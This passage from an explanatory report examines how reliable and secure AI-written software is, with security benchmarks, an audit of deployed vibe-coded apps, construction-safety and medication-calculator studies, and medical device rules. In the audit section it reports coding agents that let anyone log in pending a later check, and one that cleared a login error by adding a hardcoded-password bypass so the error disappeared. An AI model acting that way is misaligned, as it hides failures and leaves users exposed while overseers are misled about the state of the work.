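| February | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% |
| March | Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 21.8% |
| March | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% |
| April | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| September | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| September | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% |

From March to September, the best working score barely changed, while the best secure score rose from 21.8% to 37.4%. Even so, only 67 of the 156 Fable 5.1 solutions that passed every functional test were also secure, and Haynes compares merging such code because it passes the tests to flipping a coin.

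Haynes illustrates this with a repair to the programming language Vyper. The program has to copy a list's contents before it stores the list's new length. If somebody swaps the two steps, every functional test still passes, but an attacker can write data past the end of the list.

These scores may be inflated because the projects are public, and a model that saw the original repair during training may reproduce it without working anything out. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Endor Labs looks for such cases and removes them, which cut Claude Opus 5's secure score from 46.4% to 32.4% and Fable 5.1's from 41.3% to 37.4%. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports no confirmed cases for Astra and puts Fable 5.1 at 36.9%, which differs from the earlier 37.4% by one task. Endor Labs sells security tools for coding agents, so it benefits from low scores, but its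 February result for Claude Sonnet 4 is fairly close to what Zhao and colleagues found.

These percentages come only from tasks that a human programmer first got wrong, so they do not mean that models write insecure code most of the time. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the original human version failed the security tests, which makes the human score zero by design. A fair comparison between people and models would need features that were not chosen for their pitfalls.

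### An audit of apps in real use

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) covers the software closest to the kind an untrained operator makes. The researchers collected 9,041 open-source applications in which Claude Code or Lovable had made the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. The median application had 8,254 lines and took about eight days from first commit to last. Of the web applications, 984 were live on the internet, and the researchers randomly chose 200 of these to audit.

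AI auditing tools produced 11,150 raw reports of flaws. Merging duplicates and testing whether each flaw was exploitable left 1,287 candidates, and the researchers kept the 1,186 that two researchers independently judged to be real. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one of these flaws. The researchers rated about two thirds of the flaws high or critical in severity. The most common kind, found in 64% of the applications, was broken access control, where the program fails to check whether a user may see or do something. One application with this flaw, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large amount of customer information.

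Audited applications with up to 5,000 lines of code had 0.85 flaws per thousand lines, compared with 0.22 in those with more than 20,000 lines, though only 15 applications were in the smaller group. A home-made medication tracker would probably fall in that group.

The commit histories also show how some of the flaws arose. In one application, an agent wrote a login page before the database had anywhere to store passwords. It left a note to add the password check later and meanwhile let in anybody who entered a registered email address. The app went live without the check. In another, the agent added a key check to new parts of the program but left 11 older entry points open. Elsewhere, an agent got round a login error by adding a second login with a fixed password written into the code, so the owner would have seen the error disappear.

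Deng and colleagues didn't compare these applications with hand-built ones, so the audit can't show that vibe coding made them worse. Small hand-built websites are often insecure too. The sample contains only applications whose owners had published the code, and the auditors worked from that code, which makes flaws easier to find than they would be for someone without it. The 91% is best read as a description of what is online, so anyone who uses a publicly available vibe-coded app of this sort should expect it to have a security hole.

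### What kinds of bug models write

For calculations, the type of bug matters more than the total number. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research on bug types, and a revised version covers 126 studies up to June 2026. These studies most often report functional bugs, where the program does the wrong thing, and stability bugs, such as crashes. Gao and colleagues trace a substantial share of the bugs to hallucination, where a model makes something up, such as a function that doesn't exist. The ranking partly reflects what researchers chose to look for, so it doesn't measure how often each type occurs in practice.

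A call to a function that doesn't exist usually stops the program, which even an untrained operator will notice. Other bugs are harder to notice. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe a study in which Tambon and colleagues sorted 333 bugs in Python code by hand. The two most common patterns were misinterpreting the request and failing to handle corner cases, which are unusual inputs.

The car park program has had one of each: the by-the-minute charge and the midnight defect. Gao and colleagues also cite a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who found syntax errors (code that breaks the rules of the programming language) the easiest to fix. They found misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases hard to diagnose. An untrained operator would have a harder time than these respondents, who could read code.

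Tambon and colleagues studied early models such as CodeGen. Today's models surely write fewer of these bugs per program, but it is less clear that the mix of bug types has improved. A model that is better at the programming language can avoid inventing functions, but nothing in the language shows whether the program's owner meant whole hours or minutes.

### Why outages are weak evidence

Outages, unlike these indirect measures, are real failures that affect people, but yearly totals can't separate the effect of AI tools from other causes. CodeRabbit cites a report in which pull requests per author rose by 20% in a year while incidents per pull request rose by 23.5%, which implies about 48% more incidents per author (1.20 × 1.235 ≈ 1.48). AI tools spread quickly in the same period, but companies may also have reviewed each change less carefully, taken on more complicated systems or become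 better at recording incidents.

Single outages are no easier to interpret, because blaming AI for one requires knowing which change caused it and whether a model wrote that change, and outsiders rarely know either. After outages in November 2026, Microsoft denied that AI agents were involved. The company has an obvious interest in denying this, and outsiders can't easily check the denial, but the suspicion that prompted it isn't evidence either. Even if no agent was at work during an outage, a model could have written the faulty code months earlier.

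Even confirmed links between outages and model-written code would not show that models make more mistakes than programmers. If models wrote 80% of a company's changes and made mistakes as often as its programmers, about 80% of the outages caused by faulty changes would come from model-written code.

Outages are also the wrong measure of reliability for dose, tax or credit calculations, because a calculator that gives incorrect results without raising an error stays online and never appears in an incident report.

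## Does it matter who gives the model its instructions?

Most of the defect counts so far cover code that programmers asked for. Suppose instead that a foreman on a building site asks a model for a quick app to check whether a 15-foot trench needs a shield, the steel box that protects workers if the walls collapse, but doesn't mention the soil type. A crew can often slope the sides back instead of using a shield. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, requires each side of this trench to slope back about 11 feet in the most stable soil (Type A) and more than 22 feet in the least stable (Type C).

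Skill could matter at three points here: stating the requirement, noticing a wrong result, and knowing what to test. A safety manager would probably have named the soil type. A skilled user might also notice that "no shield needed" is wrong for a narrow trench in loose sand. OSHA requires an engineer to design the slopes of any trench deeper than 20 feet, so someone who knows this would enter 21 feet and check whether the app still gives an ordinary answer. A foreman with long experience may be good at noticing wrong results but poor at the other two.

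### An experiment with construction-safety calculators

The foreman's request comes from *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (Uddin, 2026), which tested what happens when people on building sites vibe code their own safety tools. Uddin had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 150 requests, 50 for each of three invented people. The safety manager uses technical terms, cites the regulation and supplies the numbers. The foreman is in a hurry but gives most of the facts. The worker is vague and leaves out figures that the calculation needs.

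Uddin sent each request once to each of three models, which produced 450 Python scripts, and ran every script in isolation with a five-second limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro then graded the scripts against the OSHA regulations. 384 scripts (85.3%) ran without crashing, but the grader found wrong safety logic in 174 of those, a silent-failure rate of 45.3%.

| Model | Scripts that ran, of 150 | Silent failures among those that ran | Correct, of 150 |
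|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 102 (68.0%) | 36 (35.3%) | 66 (44.0%) |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 142 (94.7%) | 80 (56.3%) | 62 (41.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 140 (93.3%) | 58 (41.4%) | 82 (54.7%) |
| All three | 384 (85.3%) | 174 (45.3%) | 210 (46.7%) |

Of the three models, GPT-4o-Mini wrote scripts that ran most often but were correct least often, so an operator who chose a model by whether its scripts ran would have picked the least accurate one. Only 16% of all scripts contained code to handle bad input. Nearly a third printed only a figure, such as a maximum load, and not whether the current setup was safe.

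Persona affected a different measure, the share of scripts that contained invented values for missing facts. The grader found these in 64.7% of scripts for the safety manager, 82.0% for the foreman and 87.3% for the worker. The difference between the foreman and the worker could be due to chance.

### Which of its findings survive

The persona result is the weakest part. Uddin used a system prompt (standing instructions sent with each request) to tell every model to "hardcode realistic test variables for any missing information" and to bar scripts from asking the user for input. A model that wrote "Type A" into the foreman's script was therefore following its instructions. Uddin also designed the worker's requests to omit numbers, so the models had to make up more values.

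Uddin concludes that informality and stress themselves make the output less safe. The experiment can't show this, because it never changed the tone of a request while keeping the facts the same. The paper also doesn't report silent-failure rates by persona, so it offers no evidence that the worker's calculators were wrong more often than the manager's. The grading rules are also inconsistent, because "true" on the invented-values measure means opposite things in two places.

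The 45.3% figure is more reliable, but it describes small, cheap models that were already old. Uddin had a fair reason for choosing them, since a worker with a phone would probably use a free service, but their failure rate can't be taken as that of a current coding agent. The instruction to fill gaps may also have raised the rate, because a script for the foreman's trench can't be reliably right without the soil type.

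The same model wrote the requests and graded the results, but a check by human graders makes this less of a concern. Two software developers independently graded 90 of the scripts, and agreement among the three graders was 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper describes the two as software developers, not safety engineers, so all three graders could still have misread a regulation in the same way.

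The evidence shows only that small models given one message and no chance to ask questions often produced safety calculators that ran normally but were wrong. It is not known how often current models do this, or how much it depends on the person asking.

### Stating what the program should do

Experiments with real people give a better idea of how much the request matters. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, had 100 students build three small apps with Claude Sonnet 4 without seeing the code. The students explored a finished sample app and had to describe for themselves what the model should copy or add, because they had no written specification to paste in.

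Students who scored higher on a computer science test built better apps (a correlation of 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and so did better writers (0.29). The stronger students' advantage may have come partly from their prompts, since prompt quality correlated with app quality at 0.48. It can't have come from reading the code, because nobody could read it. Practice with chatbots doesn't explain it either, because students who used them more often did slightly worse.

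These are correlations, and the two test scores together account for only about a fifth of the variation in results. The link with computer science remained after the researchers controlled for general reasoning ability, but the link with writing became weak enough that it could be due to chance.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite. The study gave 54 computer science students a full list of requirements for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some students used a coding agent running GPT-4.1, and others used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. Students who knew more about web programming wrote more accurate code with the chatbot, but this knowledge made no clear difference to accuracy with the agent. Among students using the agent, the weaker ones understood their code less.

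The most likely reason for the conflict is that Balepur and colleagues had already written the specification. An agent can apparently make up for weak programming skills once somebody has specified what the program must do, but the person writing that specification still benefits from training. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differed and nearly everyone with the agent scored well. All participants in both studies had studied some computer science, so the gap may be wider for an untrained operator.

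There is also evidence from current models, although it comes from web tasks such as ordering food or comparing products. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) kept 74 tasks the same and varied only who asked, with a model playing each person. Across nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, average completion was 69% with the original wording, 50% when a simulated expert asked and 40% when a simulated older adult with a secondary education asked. Every model completed more tasks for the expert than for any of the other three simulated groups.

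Omissions explain only part of this. Requirements that nobody mentioned accounted for 23% of the older adults' losses and 6% of the experts'. In about 60% of all cases that lost points, the agent acted on what the user had asked for and still got something wrong. Another 11% were not really failures, because the user had asked the agent to stop for a review.

### Could a better model make up the difference?

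*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) concluded from that year's research that people without training would probably struggle to produce complex software by vibe coding alone. This may change as models improve. A competent human contractor would ask the foreman about the soil and test the app on several trenches before handing it over. If a model did the same, it would matter much less who typed the request.

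In early 2026, models were bad at asking for information they needed. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks, made several essential facts in each one missing, ambiguous or contradictory, and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated colleague. On the software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69% within three attempts when it had all the facts from the start, but only 9% when it had to ask for them. GPT-5.4 fell from 67% to 1%. Its questions resolved only 27% of the gaps, and it mostly relied on assumptions instead.

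The benchmark leaves out tasks that an agent could solve by guessing well, so agents should do better on ordinary requests than on the benchmark. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and the improvement carried over to a different type of task, so developers can improve how well models ask.

The best evidence for the optimistic view comes from *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which built 100 software projects from real freelance jobs worth at least $4,000 each and gave agents incomplete requests. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the projects without asking questions, 49% after questioning a simulated client, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that questioned the client, completing 67% of the projects.

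The gain from asking is very large, but the setup favoured it. The instructions told agents to clarify the important details. The client was a model that held the complete requirements, and another model checked each reply for accuracy before the agent saw it. A real foreman may not know how OSHA classifies the soil in the trench. *RealSWE* (2026) notes that users may leave out information because they don't recognise its value or haven't worked out what they want. *Asking What Matters* (2026) likewise distinguishes whether users can answer an agent's questions from whether the agent asks them.

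Asking questions also helps only if they concern something the user left out. In the web-task experiment, the researchers reran GPT-6 Astra and required it to ask at least one question before acting. Its completion rate on the simulated people's requests didn't improve, going from 43.4% to 42.1%. In the main runs, only 24% of the agents' questions concerned something the user had left out. Asking probably helped more in the freelance projects because their opening requests left out much more.

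There is less evidence on whether agents test their own work well. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared agents' plans with the points that a complete plan should contain. Claude Code's plans covered 80% of the points about where to change the program but only 42% of those about constraints and checks. Codex's plans covered 66% and 37%. An agent may also run tests that it didn't plan, but these may rest on the same guesses as its code.

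Stronger models should therefore narrow the gap for operators who know the answers but forgot to give them. A foreman who doesn't know the soil class benefits only if the model explains why it matters and how to find out. None of these experiments tested that with real people.

### Are untrained operators overconfident?

The best-known result on confidence comes from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Neil Perry and colleagues, 2023), in which 47 people did security-related programming tasks, some of them using an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and worked harder on their prompts produced fewer security holes. The assistant is now several generations old, and the participants wrote and edited code themselves, which an untrained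 operator doesn't do.

More recent surveys don't suggest that people trust AI-generated code blindly. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups held similar views of the code, including that it is often flawed and can look right but behave wrongly.

About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, while the only respondents who said they never check were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely to give up on fixing an error because they couldn't understand the code. After the researchers controlled for how much people used these tools and how much they programmed without AI, the group people belonged to no longer predicted these habits, but regular programming without AI did predict more checking. All of this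 is self-reported, and a quarter of the respondents whom the researchers could match to a questionnaire from four weeks earlier had described their experience level differently then.

Students with some training also seem to know their weaknesses. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) reports a survey of 33 students who had just used coding agents for a course assignment. Of these, 61% believed they could write instructions that get the result they want, and 58% believed they could notice when the agent doesn't follow them. Only 36% believed they could judge whether the code is correct, and 52% doubted they could write tests.

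Knowing about the risk in general doesn't prevent overconfidence about a particular program. *The Vibe-Check Protocol* (Aiersilan, 2026) describes a classroom study by Rojas-Galeano in which 20 undergraduates completed programming tasks with AI help and then tried to extend the work alone. Students who had rated their understanding highly did markedly worse without the help. Fawzy and colleagues found no study that directly measures how the gap between confidence and code quality varies with experience, so it is unclear whether untrained operators are more overconfident than programmers or just less able to check the code.

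### What knowledge of the subject can catch

A person who knows the subject can catch an error that shows up in an ordinary case. OSHA requires a scaffold to hold four times its maximum intended load, and Uddin's grader looked for scripts that mistakenly used a safety factor of two. For a scaffold that can hold 8,000 pounds, such a script would allow 4,000 pounds instead of 2,000. A safety manager who knows roughly what the scaffold normally carries would see that the figure is too high without reading any code.

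Knowledge of the subject also suggests which unusual cases to test, but only where the subject itself has a boundary, such as the 20-foot rule for trenches. The program can add errors of its own. The app might treat an empty soil box as Type A, cut a depth of 15.5 feet down to 15, or keep the last trench's soil type when the foreman enters a new depth. Knowing about soil wouldn't lead anyone to test for these errors. A programmer would test for them because programs often make them, but might never think of entering 21 feet.

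People can miss errors even in their own field. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed ten marketing and sales professionals eight data analyses by the model Llama 3.1 70B. Instead of code, the participants saw plain-language explanations, which the researchers had corrected where necessary to match what the code did. Each task included a warning that the model often makes mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus.

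The participants didn't catch any flaw consistently, and all ten missed some of the serious ones. Most didn't notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks had ignored holidays, even though accounting for holidays is basic marketing knowledge. They were better at spotting a wrong step in an explanation than at noticing that a step was missing. The foreman may therefore not notice if the app never mentions soil.

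In one task, the model had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed the flaw. In a second survey, eight of nine noticed it when the explanation listed the model's steps separately, but only four of nine did when each step also came with two technical alternatives. The groups are tiny, but spotting the flaw required no knowledge of marketing or programming, and about half of those who read the ordinary explanation missed it.

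## What can go wrong in medication software?

Most people who build a medication app know the medicine better than they know code. A patient knows roughly how many tablets they take and a nurse knows the usual dose, so they would notice a wildly wrong answer. The errors that reach a patient look like plausible doses, and they differ with what the app does. A tracker records what somebody took and when, and often works out when they may take more. A dose calculator uses facts about a patient to work out how much to give. An interaction alert warns that two medicines are risky together.

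### Trackers and the clock

Suppose a painkiller's label requires six hours between doses, and someone in Chicago takes a dose at 23:00 on a Saturday in March. A medication tracker adds six hours to the clock time and allows the next dose at 05:00. But the clocks go forward from 02:00 to 03:00 that night, so the tracker allows the next dose after only five hours.

Taking one painkiller early will rarely hurt anybody, but the same code can make a larger error when the user changes time zones. A passenger flying from New York to London takes a dose an hour before landing, when their phone shows 02:00. After landing, the phone switches to London time and shows 08:00. The tracker subtracts the first time from the second, gets six hours and allows another dose, although only one hour has passed.

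A programmer would prevent both faults by storing each time in UTC, a worldwide standard time that doesn't change in summer, and converting it to local time only for display. An untrained operator is unlikely to ask for this, and trying the app at home on an ordinary weekday wouldn't reveal either fault.

A daily dose limit can fail at midnight if the code counts doses by calendar date. Suppose a drug's limits are at least four hours between doses and no more than four doses in any 24 hours. A patient can take it at 11:00, 15:00, 19:00 and 23:00, and the count returns to zero an hour later. The app then allows doses at 03:00 and 07:00, which makes six in 20 hours. This can happen on any night, and it affects patients in enough pain to take every dose the app permits.

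A tracker also contains only what people enter. If one parent gives a child a painkiller and forgets to record it, the app shows the other parent that a dose is allowed. The same happens if the child has had a cold remedy that contains the painkiller under another name. Sometimes there isn't enough information to decide, and an app that can show only "yes" or "wait" can't show that.

*Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) tests language models directly on questions of this kind. Its benchmark, DoseBench, checks whether models approve over-the-counter doses that break the dosing rules, and whether they give a definite answer when information is missing. It doesn't test model-written code, but anyone testing a tracker could also include cases with no safe yes-or-no answer.

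### Dose calculators and the wrong unit

Take an invented drug with a dose of 15 mg per kilogram of body weight and a maximum of 1,000 mg:

dose in mg = the smaller of (15 × weight in kg) and 1,000

At 15 mg per kg, a six-year-old who weighs 20 kg should get 300 mg. If the child's parent enters the weight in pounds, as 44, and the program treats it as kilograms, it returns 15 × 44 = 660 mg, which is 2.2 times the right dose.

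The cap is the rule's only safety limit, and it doesn't stop this error because 660 mg is less than 1,000 mg. It takes effect only when the number entered is above 66.7. If the weight is entered in pounds, that means a patient heavier than about 30 kg, so the cap doesn't protect small children. For a 70 kg adult who enters 154 pounds, the cap removes the error completely, because the correct dose is 1,000 mg anyway.

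| Check | What happens when the parent types 44 |
|---|---|
| The weight is a number above zero | The program accepts it |
| The weight is below 200 kg | The program accepts it |
| The dose is no more than 1,000 mg | The program accepts it, because the dose is 660 mg |
| The screen repeats the weight as "44 kg" | The parent may notice, or may not |
| The weight is plausible for the child's age | The program stops, because 44 kg is about twice what a six-year-old normally weighs |

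The check that works compares the entered weight with the child's age, which the dosing rule never mentions. A model can follow the rule exactly and still omit this check, and formal verification against the rule would not detect the omission. The check will also miss some wrong weights, because its limit must allow for unusually heavy teenagers.

*From correct arithmetic to clinical safety* (Ahmed, 2026) lists pounds entered as kilograms among the mistakes developers should expect. The article suggests testing hard stops, which block calculations from an implausible weight or age, as well as repeating inputs back with their units.

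Liquid medicines add another possible source of error, because the dose must be converted to a volume. If the invented drug comes as a syrup with 50 mg per millilitre, a 300 mg dose is 6 ml. If the pharmacy supplies a weaker syrup with 25 mg per millilitre, the right volume is 12 ml, and an app that always calculates for the stronger syrup will halve the child's dose.

A calculator can also use the wrong rule, even when its arithmetic is correct. Ahmed found this error in a prototype Ahmed had built to calculate children's fluids. Children with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, need fluid to replace what they have lost, and many have already received some in a rapid dose called a bolus. As Ahmed reads the British guideline, doctors should subtract a routine first bolus from the amount still to replace, but not a bolus that treats shock. The prototype subtracts both.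 If a 20 kg child has lost 1,000 ml and received 400 ml for shock, doctors should still replace 1,000 ml on that reading, but the prototype calculates 600 ml.

Ahmed's automated tests missed the fault because they checked the program's arithmetic against the same misreading of the rule. Finding the fault required comparing the whole guideline with the program's logic. Ahmed doesn't say whether a model wrote any of the code, but a model that writes both the code and its tests can misread a rule the same way in both.

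The prototype is for research and teaching, and Ahmed had not yet corrected it when the article appeared in November 2026. A correction may not reach every user, because the calculator works offline from a copy saved on the user's device, and that copy can stay in use after the public version changes.

### Interaction alerts and silence

Interaction-alert software compares a patient's medicines with a list of risky pairs. Suppose the list pairs warfarin, a blood thinner, with ibuprofen, because taking them together raises the risk of bleeding. A patient who enters ibuprofen and "Coumadin", a brand name for warfarin, gets no alert if the code compares only the words. The screen looks the same as it would if the program had recognised both medicines and found no problem.

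A test with "warfarin" and "ibuprofen" would pass. To find the failures, the operator would have to try brand names, misspellings and combination products, and know which pairs should raise an alert. If the model wrote the list of pairs from memory, the operator can't tell which are missing. The software could show "not recognised" beside any name it can't match, but that wouldn't reveal missing pairs.

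Adding a warning for every conceivable pair of drugs isn't a good answer, because people who see warnings for every prescription soon learn to dismiss them. There is also less evidence about alerts than about dose calculators. *Functions of mHealth Diabetes Apps That Enable the Provision of Pharmaceutical Care*, a 2022 review of popular diabetes apps, found none that checked for drug interactions.

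### What human developers got wrong

Human-written dose calculators provide a baseline for judging AI-generated ones. In *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose*, Huckvale, Adomaviciute and colleagues (2015) assessed all 46 English-language insulin calculators they could find in the UK app stores in 2013. People with diabetes use these calculators before meals, and too much insulin can push their blood sugar dangerously low.

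A mealtime insulin dose is the sum of a meal dose and a correction. The meal dose is the grams of carbohydrate in the meal divided by the grams that one unit of insulin covers. The correction is the current blood glucose minus the target, divided by the fall in glucose that one unit causes. For example, if a meal contains 60 g of carbohydrate and one unit covers 10 g, the meal dose is 6 units. If glucose is 4 mmol/L, the target is 6 mmol/L and one unit lowers glucose by 2 mmol/L, the correction is −1 unit and the total dose is 5 units.

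Most of the apps got this arithmetic right. Huckvale and colleagues could establish the formula for 21 of them, and 18 of those gave the expected result when the inputs were complete and sensible. The trouble came from everything around the formula:

- 42 apps (91%) did not check all the numbers that a user typed, and accepted entries such as negative values.
- 27 apps (59%) calculated a dose even when a value was missing. Thirteen treated a missing glucose reading as zero. In the example, that makes the correction −3 and halves the meal dose.
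- Six apps failed to reduce the meal dose when glucose was below target, so they would have given 6 units instead of 5.
- 14 of the 19 apps with a "calculate" button left the old dose on the screen after the user changed an input.

Labels also caused problems. Some apps, mostly German ones, used insulin per amount of carbohydrate, whereas American apps used carbohydrate per unit of insulin. If someone enters "1" to mean one unit per 10 g, but the app interprets it as 1 g per unit, the app will calculate 60 units instead of 6 for a meal containing 60 g of carbohydrate.

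Thirty-one apps (67%) risked giving an inappropriate dose even when the user had set them up correctly. The 67% is the share of apps with at least one such fault, not the share of doses that were wrong. Only one app had no problems. Wicks and Chiauzzi (2015) noted in *‘Trust but verify’*, a commentary on the study, that most of the errors were in the direction of too much insulin.

Paying for an app made no significant difference. The researchers checked again in October 2014 and found 41 of the apps still on sale. Developers had updated 18 of them but fixed only one of the known faults.

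The developers are a fairly good comparison for today's untrained operators. Many told the researchers that their app was a personal project, often for a relative or friend. They could program, but many of the faults in their apps came from misunderstanding the medicine, which suggests that better code wouldn't have been enough.

Nobody seems to have repeated this assessment on newer apps. *Review of mobile applications for optimizing the follow-up care of patients* (2018) reports that most insulin calculators had not gone through clinical trials, but it doesn't test their calculations. *A decade of InsulinAPP* (2025) covers only one app, but it compares the app's recommendations with experts' prescriptions, measures whether different users get the same result, and draws on a randomised trial in which patients' glucose control was comparable to that under standard care. Agreement with the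 experts was weaker on insulin doses than on monitoring.

A good dose calculator could prevent many medication errors. *Evaluation of the Impact of a Mobile App (LoAD Calc)* reports a randomised trial in which 50 anaesthetists worked out maximum safe doses of local anaesthetic for ten written cases, with no patients at risk. Those without the app calculated an overdose in 79.2% of their answers, compared with 12.0% for those with it.

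### How well do models write clinical calculators?

*AgentMD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct test, and it used a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Its calculators estimate risks, such as a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. None calculates a dose, but the task is similar because the model has to turn a published rule into code.

The system started with about 340,000 article abstracts from the medical database PubMed. A cheaper model picked out 33,033 that seemed to describe a new risk score, and GPT-4 drafted 24,190 calculators from them, writing each scoring rule as Python functions. GPT-4 then checked each draft against its abstract on six points and kept the 2,164 that passed them all. The results below therefore cover only the 9% of drafts that passed GPT-4's check of its own work.

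Three people examined 100 of these calculators by hand, the 50 most cited and 50 chosen at random. On average, 87.6% had correct logic. The most common problem was a calculator with no working function, which a user would notice, so the share with faults a user would miss is probably smaller than the remaining 12.4%.

The researchers also ran each calculator on five invented patients and worked out the same scores by hand. The results disagreed in 42 of 500 cases, or 8.4%. For ten of the calculators, they wrote another 100 cases by hand and put some close to a cut-off. If a score adds a point at age 65, for example, code that tests for "over 65" is wrong only for patients who are exactly 65. The pass rate was 84.0% on these cases, compared with 91.6% on the first set. With only ten calculators, one or two bad ones could account for most of the failures.

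The hand calculations often relied on the same abstract the model had read, so they would miss a condition that appeared only in the full article. When the system applied established scores to real emergency notes, two of the 16 scores performed noticeably badly because the model made wrong assumptions about missing values. The insulin apps had the same weakness a decade earlier.

Models are much stronger now, so 87.6% is an outdated estimate of what a current agent would achieve. Most newer studies instead compare having a model write code with having it do the arithmetic itself, and writing code works better. In *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained three small models to write a script for each medical calculation, and the models' accuracy rose by 20 to 30 percentage points.

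Running a script fixes only the arithmetic, however. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) separately grades the formula a model uses for a medical calculation, the values it takes from the patient's notes, and the calculation itself. The error types include missing inputs and unconverted units. Perfect arithmetic wouldn't prevent either of these, nor would it help the child whose weight was entered as 44.

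### Two tools that clinicians built

WebbCalc is a free website that helps emergency doctors choose antibiotics for children. *Rapid Design and Deployment of a Pediatric Antibiotic and Sepsis Calculator* (Webb, 2025) describes building and launching it in nine days in May 2025, with language models writing code under a physician's oversight. The user enters the condition, the child's age and weight, and any allergies. The site returns antibiotic options with doses, liquid volumes and length of treatment. It also covers sepsis, emergency fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure.

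The results in the abstract are about 800 page views from 500 visitors in a month. The abstract doesn't compare the site's doses with a guideline or a pharmacist's calculations, and it gives no count of errors. The physician's oversight may have included such checks, but the abstract doesn't describe any. WebbCalc takes both age and weight as inputs, which is enough information to catch the pounds mistake. Webb submitted the paper to a journal that stopped considering it in March 2026.

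The second tool's development is much better documented. *AI‐assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management* (Wang, Beaudry and colleagues, 2026) describes a program from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Brachytherapy treats cancer with small radioactive seeds that doctors place in or near a tumour, and the hospital has to track every seed from delivery to implant or disposal. A physicist with no web development experience replaced the old system in about 13 hours of work, using roughly 115 prompts to Claude Code with the Sonnet 4.6 model.

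The physicist never wrote code. Before each change, the agent wrote a plan in ordinary language, and the physicist corrected and approved it. After each change, the physicist tried the feature as a user would. The finished program met all eight requirements the team had written in advance. Five staff members gave it a median usability score of 95 out of 100, compared with 32.5 for the old system.

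The researchers report that nobody outside the project reviewed the code and that there were no automated tests to show whether a change had broken existing features. They also ran a static analysis, but warn that it doesn't establish correctness. High usability scores don't show that the software is correct either, and a wrong figure is easier to believe on a clear screen.

Wang and colleagues present the program's ease of modification as a strength, but it also looks like a risk. To see whether others could maintain the program, they asked coworkers with minimal coding experience to change it. Changing the equation for radioactive decay took one prompt and less than ten minutes, and nobody needed to read the code. Two of the hospital's seed types are palladium-103, which loses half its activity in about 17 days, and iodine-125, which takes about 59. If a change like this gave palladium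 seeds the iodine half-life, the program would show them at 82% of their original strength after 17 days, when the true figure is 50%. Wang and colleagues count the modification as successful but don't describe a comparison with known values.

Their result covers an inventory tool, and they say it doesn't extend to calculating radiation doses or planning treatment.

### When the software is a medical device

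Whether software counts as a medical device depends mostly on its intended use, and a model-written program gets no special treatment.

In the United States, software that helps decide on treatment is generally a medical device unless an exclusion applies. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the main exclusion, which has four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as the stream of readings from a glucose monitor. It must work with medical information about a patient or from sources such as guidelines. It must support a health professional's decisions, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation rather than rely mainly on the software. The ward's prednisone calculator might qualify if it displayed its rule. An insulin calculator for patients can't qualify, because its users aren't health professionals.

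The FDA doesn't enforce its requirements against every device. FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) limits oversight to software that could endanger patients if it didn't work as intended. FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications* says the agency won't expect makers of minimal-risk software to register it or submit it for review. Such software includes tools that help patients manage a condition without suggesting specific treatment, and the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) gives medication reminders as an example. The FDA is therefore very unlikely to oversee a reminder to take a tablet at eight o'clock. A tracker that works out whether the patient may take two more tablets now is closer to suggesting treatment, so it is harder to tell whether the FDA would oversee it.

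Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, a device normally needs a CE mark before its maker can supply it. For most software that guides treatment, this involves a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices. *The AMPEL Platform* (Steinbach, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) explains an easier route under Article 5(5) for hospitals that make software for themselves. A hospital needs no notified body if it makes and uses the software within a single legal entity, establishes that no comparable product is on the market, and has an appropriate quality management system, meaning documented procedures for developing and checking the software.

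Few hospitals have done this. The University of Leipzig Medical Center began using a decision-support system called LAMPE in early 2026, and Steinbach and colleagues describe it as the first of its kind in a European hospital. Developing the concept took four years. Sharing such software is also risky, because publishing the complete code could count as placing it on the market, which would end the exemption and require the hospital to stop using it. Leipzig's public version therefore leaves out the part that reads in patient data.

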